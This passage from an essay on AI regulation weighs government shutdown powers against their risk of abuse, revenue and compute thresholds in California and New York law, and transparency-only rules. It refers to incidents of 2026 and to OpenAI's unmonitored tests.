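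The worry about abuse of power is harder to answer. An official who can switch off a dangerous model can also threaten to switch off a safe one, perhaps because its maker has criticised the government. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a sign of what such control can lead to. Time limits, published reasons and quick access to a court would make abuse less likely, though only if officials obey the courts. Leaving everything to the companies has a similar drawback, since a few executives would decide what risks other people face without giving them a say. Together, these problems are a reason to prefer narrow duties that any judge can understand, such as keeping logs, over a general power to approve or forbid models.

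Heavy rules also cost money to follow, and the cost may fall hardest on small developers. California and New York reduced this problem by placing most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company with a very capable agent escapes those duties. A threshold based on computing power has a similar weakness, because efficient training can produce a dangerous model below it. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

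There is little evidence about which rules work. Nobody has shown that an audit or a published framework would have stopped any of the incidents of 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is convincing for questions on which experts disagree, such as how to test a model's aims, but less convincing for precautions that security engineers have recommended for decades. Under a law that required only transparency, OpenAI could have disclosed that it did not monitor its most dangerous tests and still run them.
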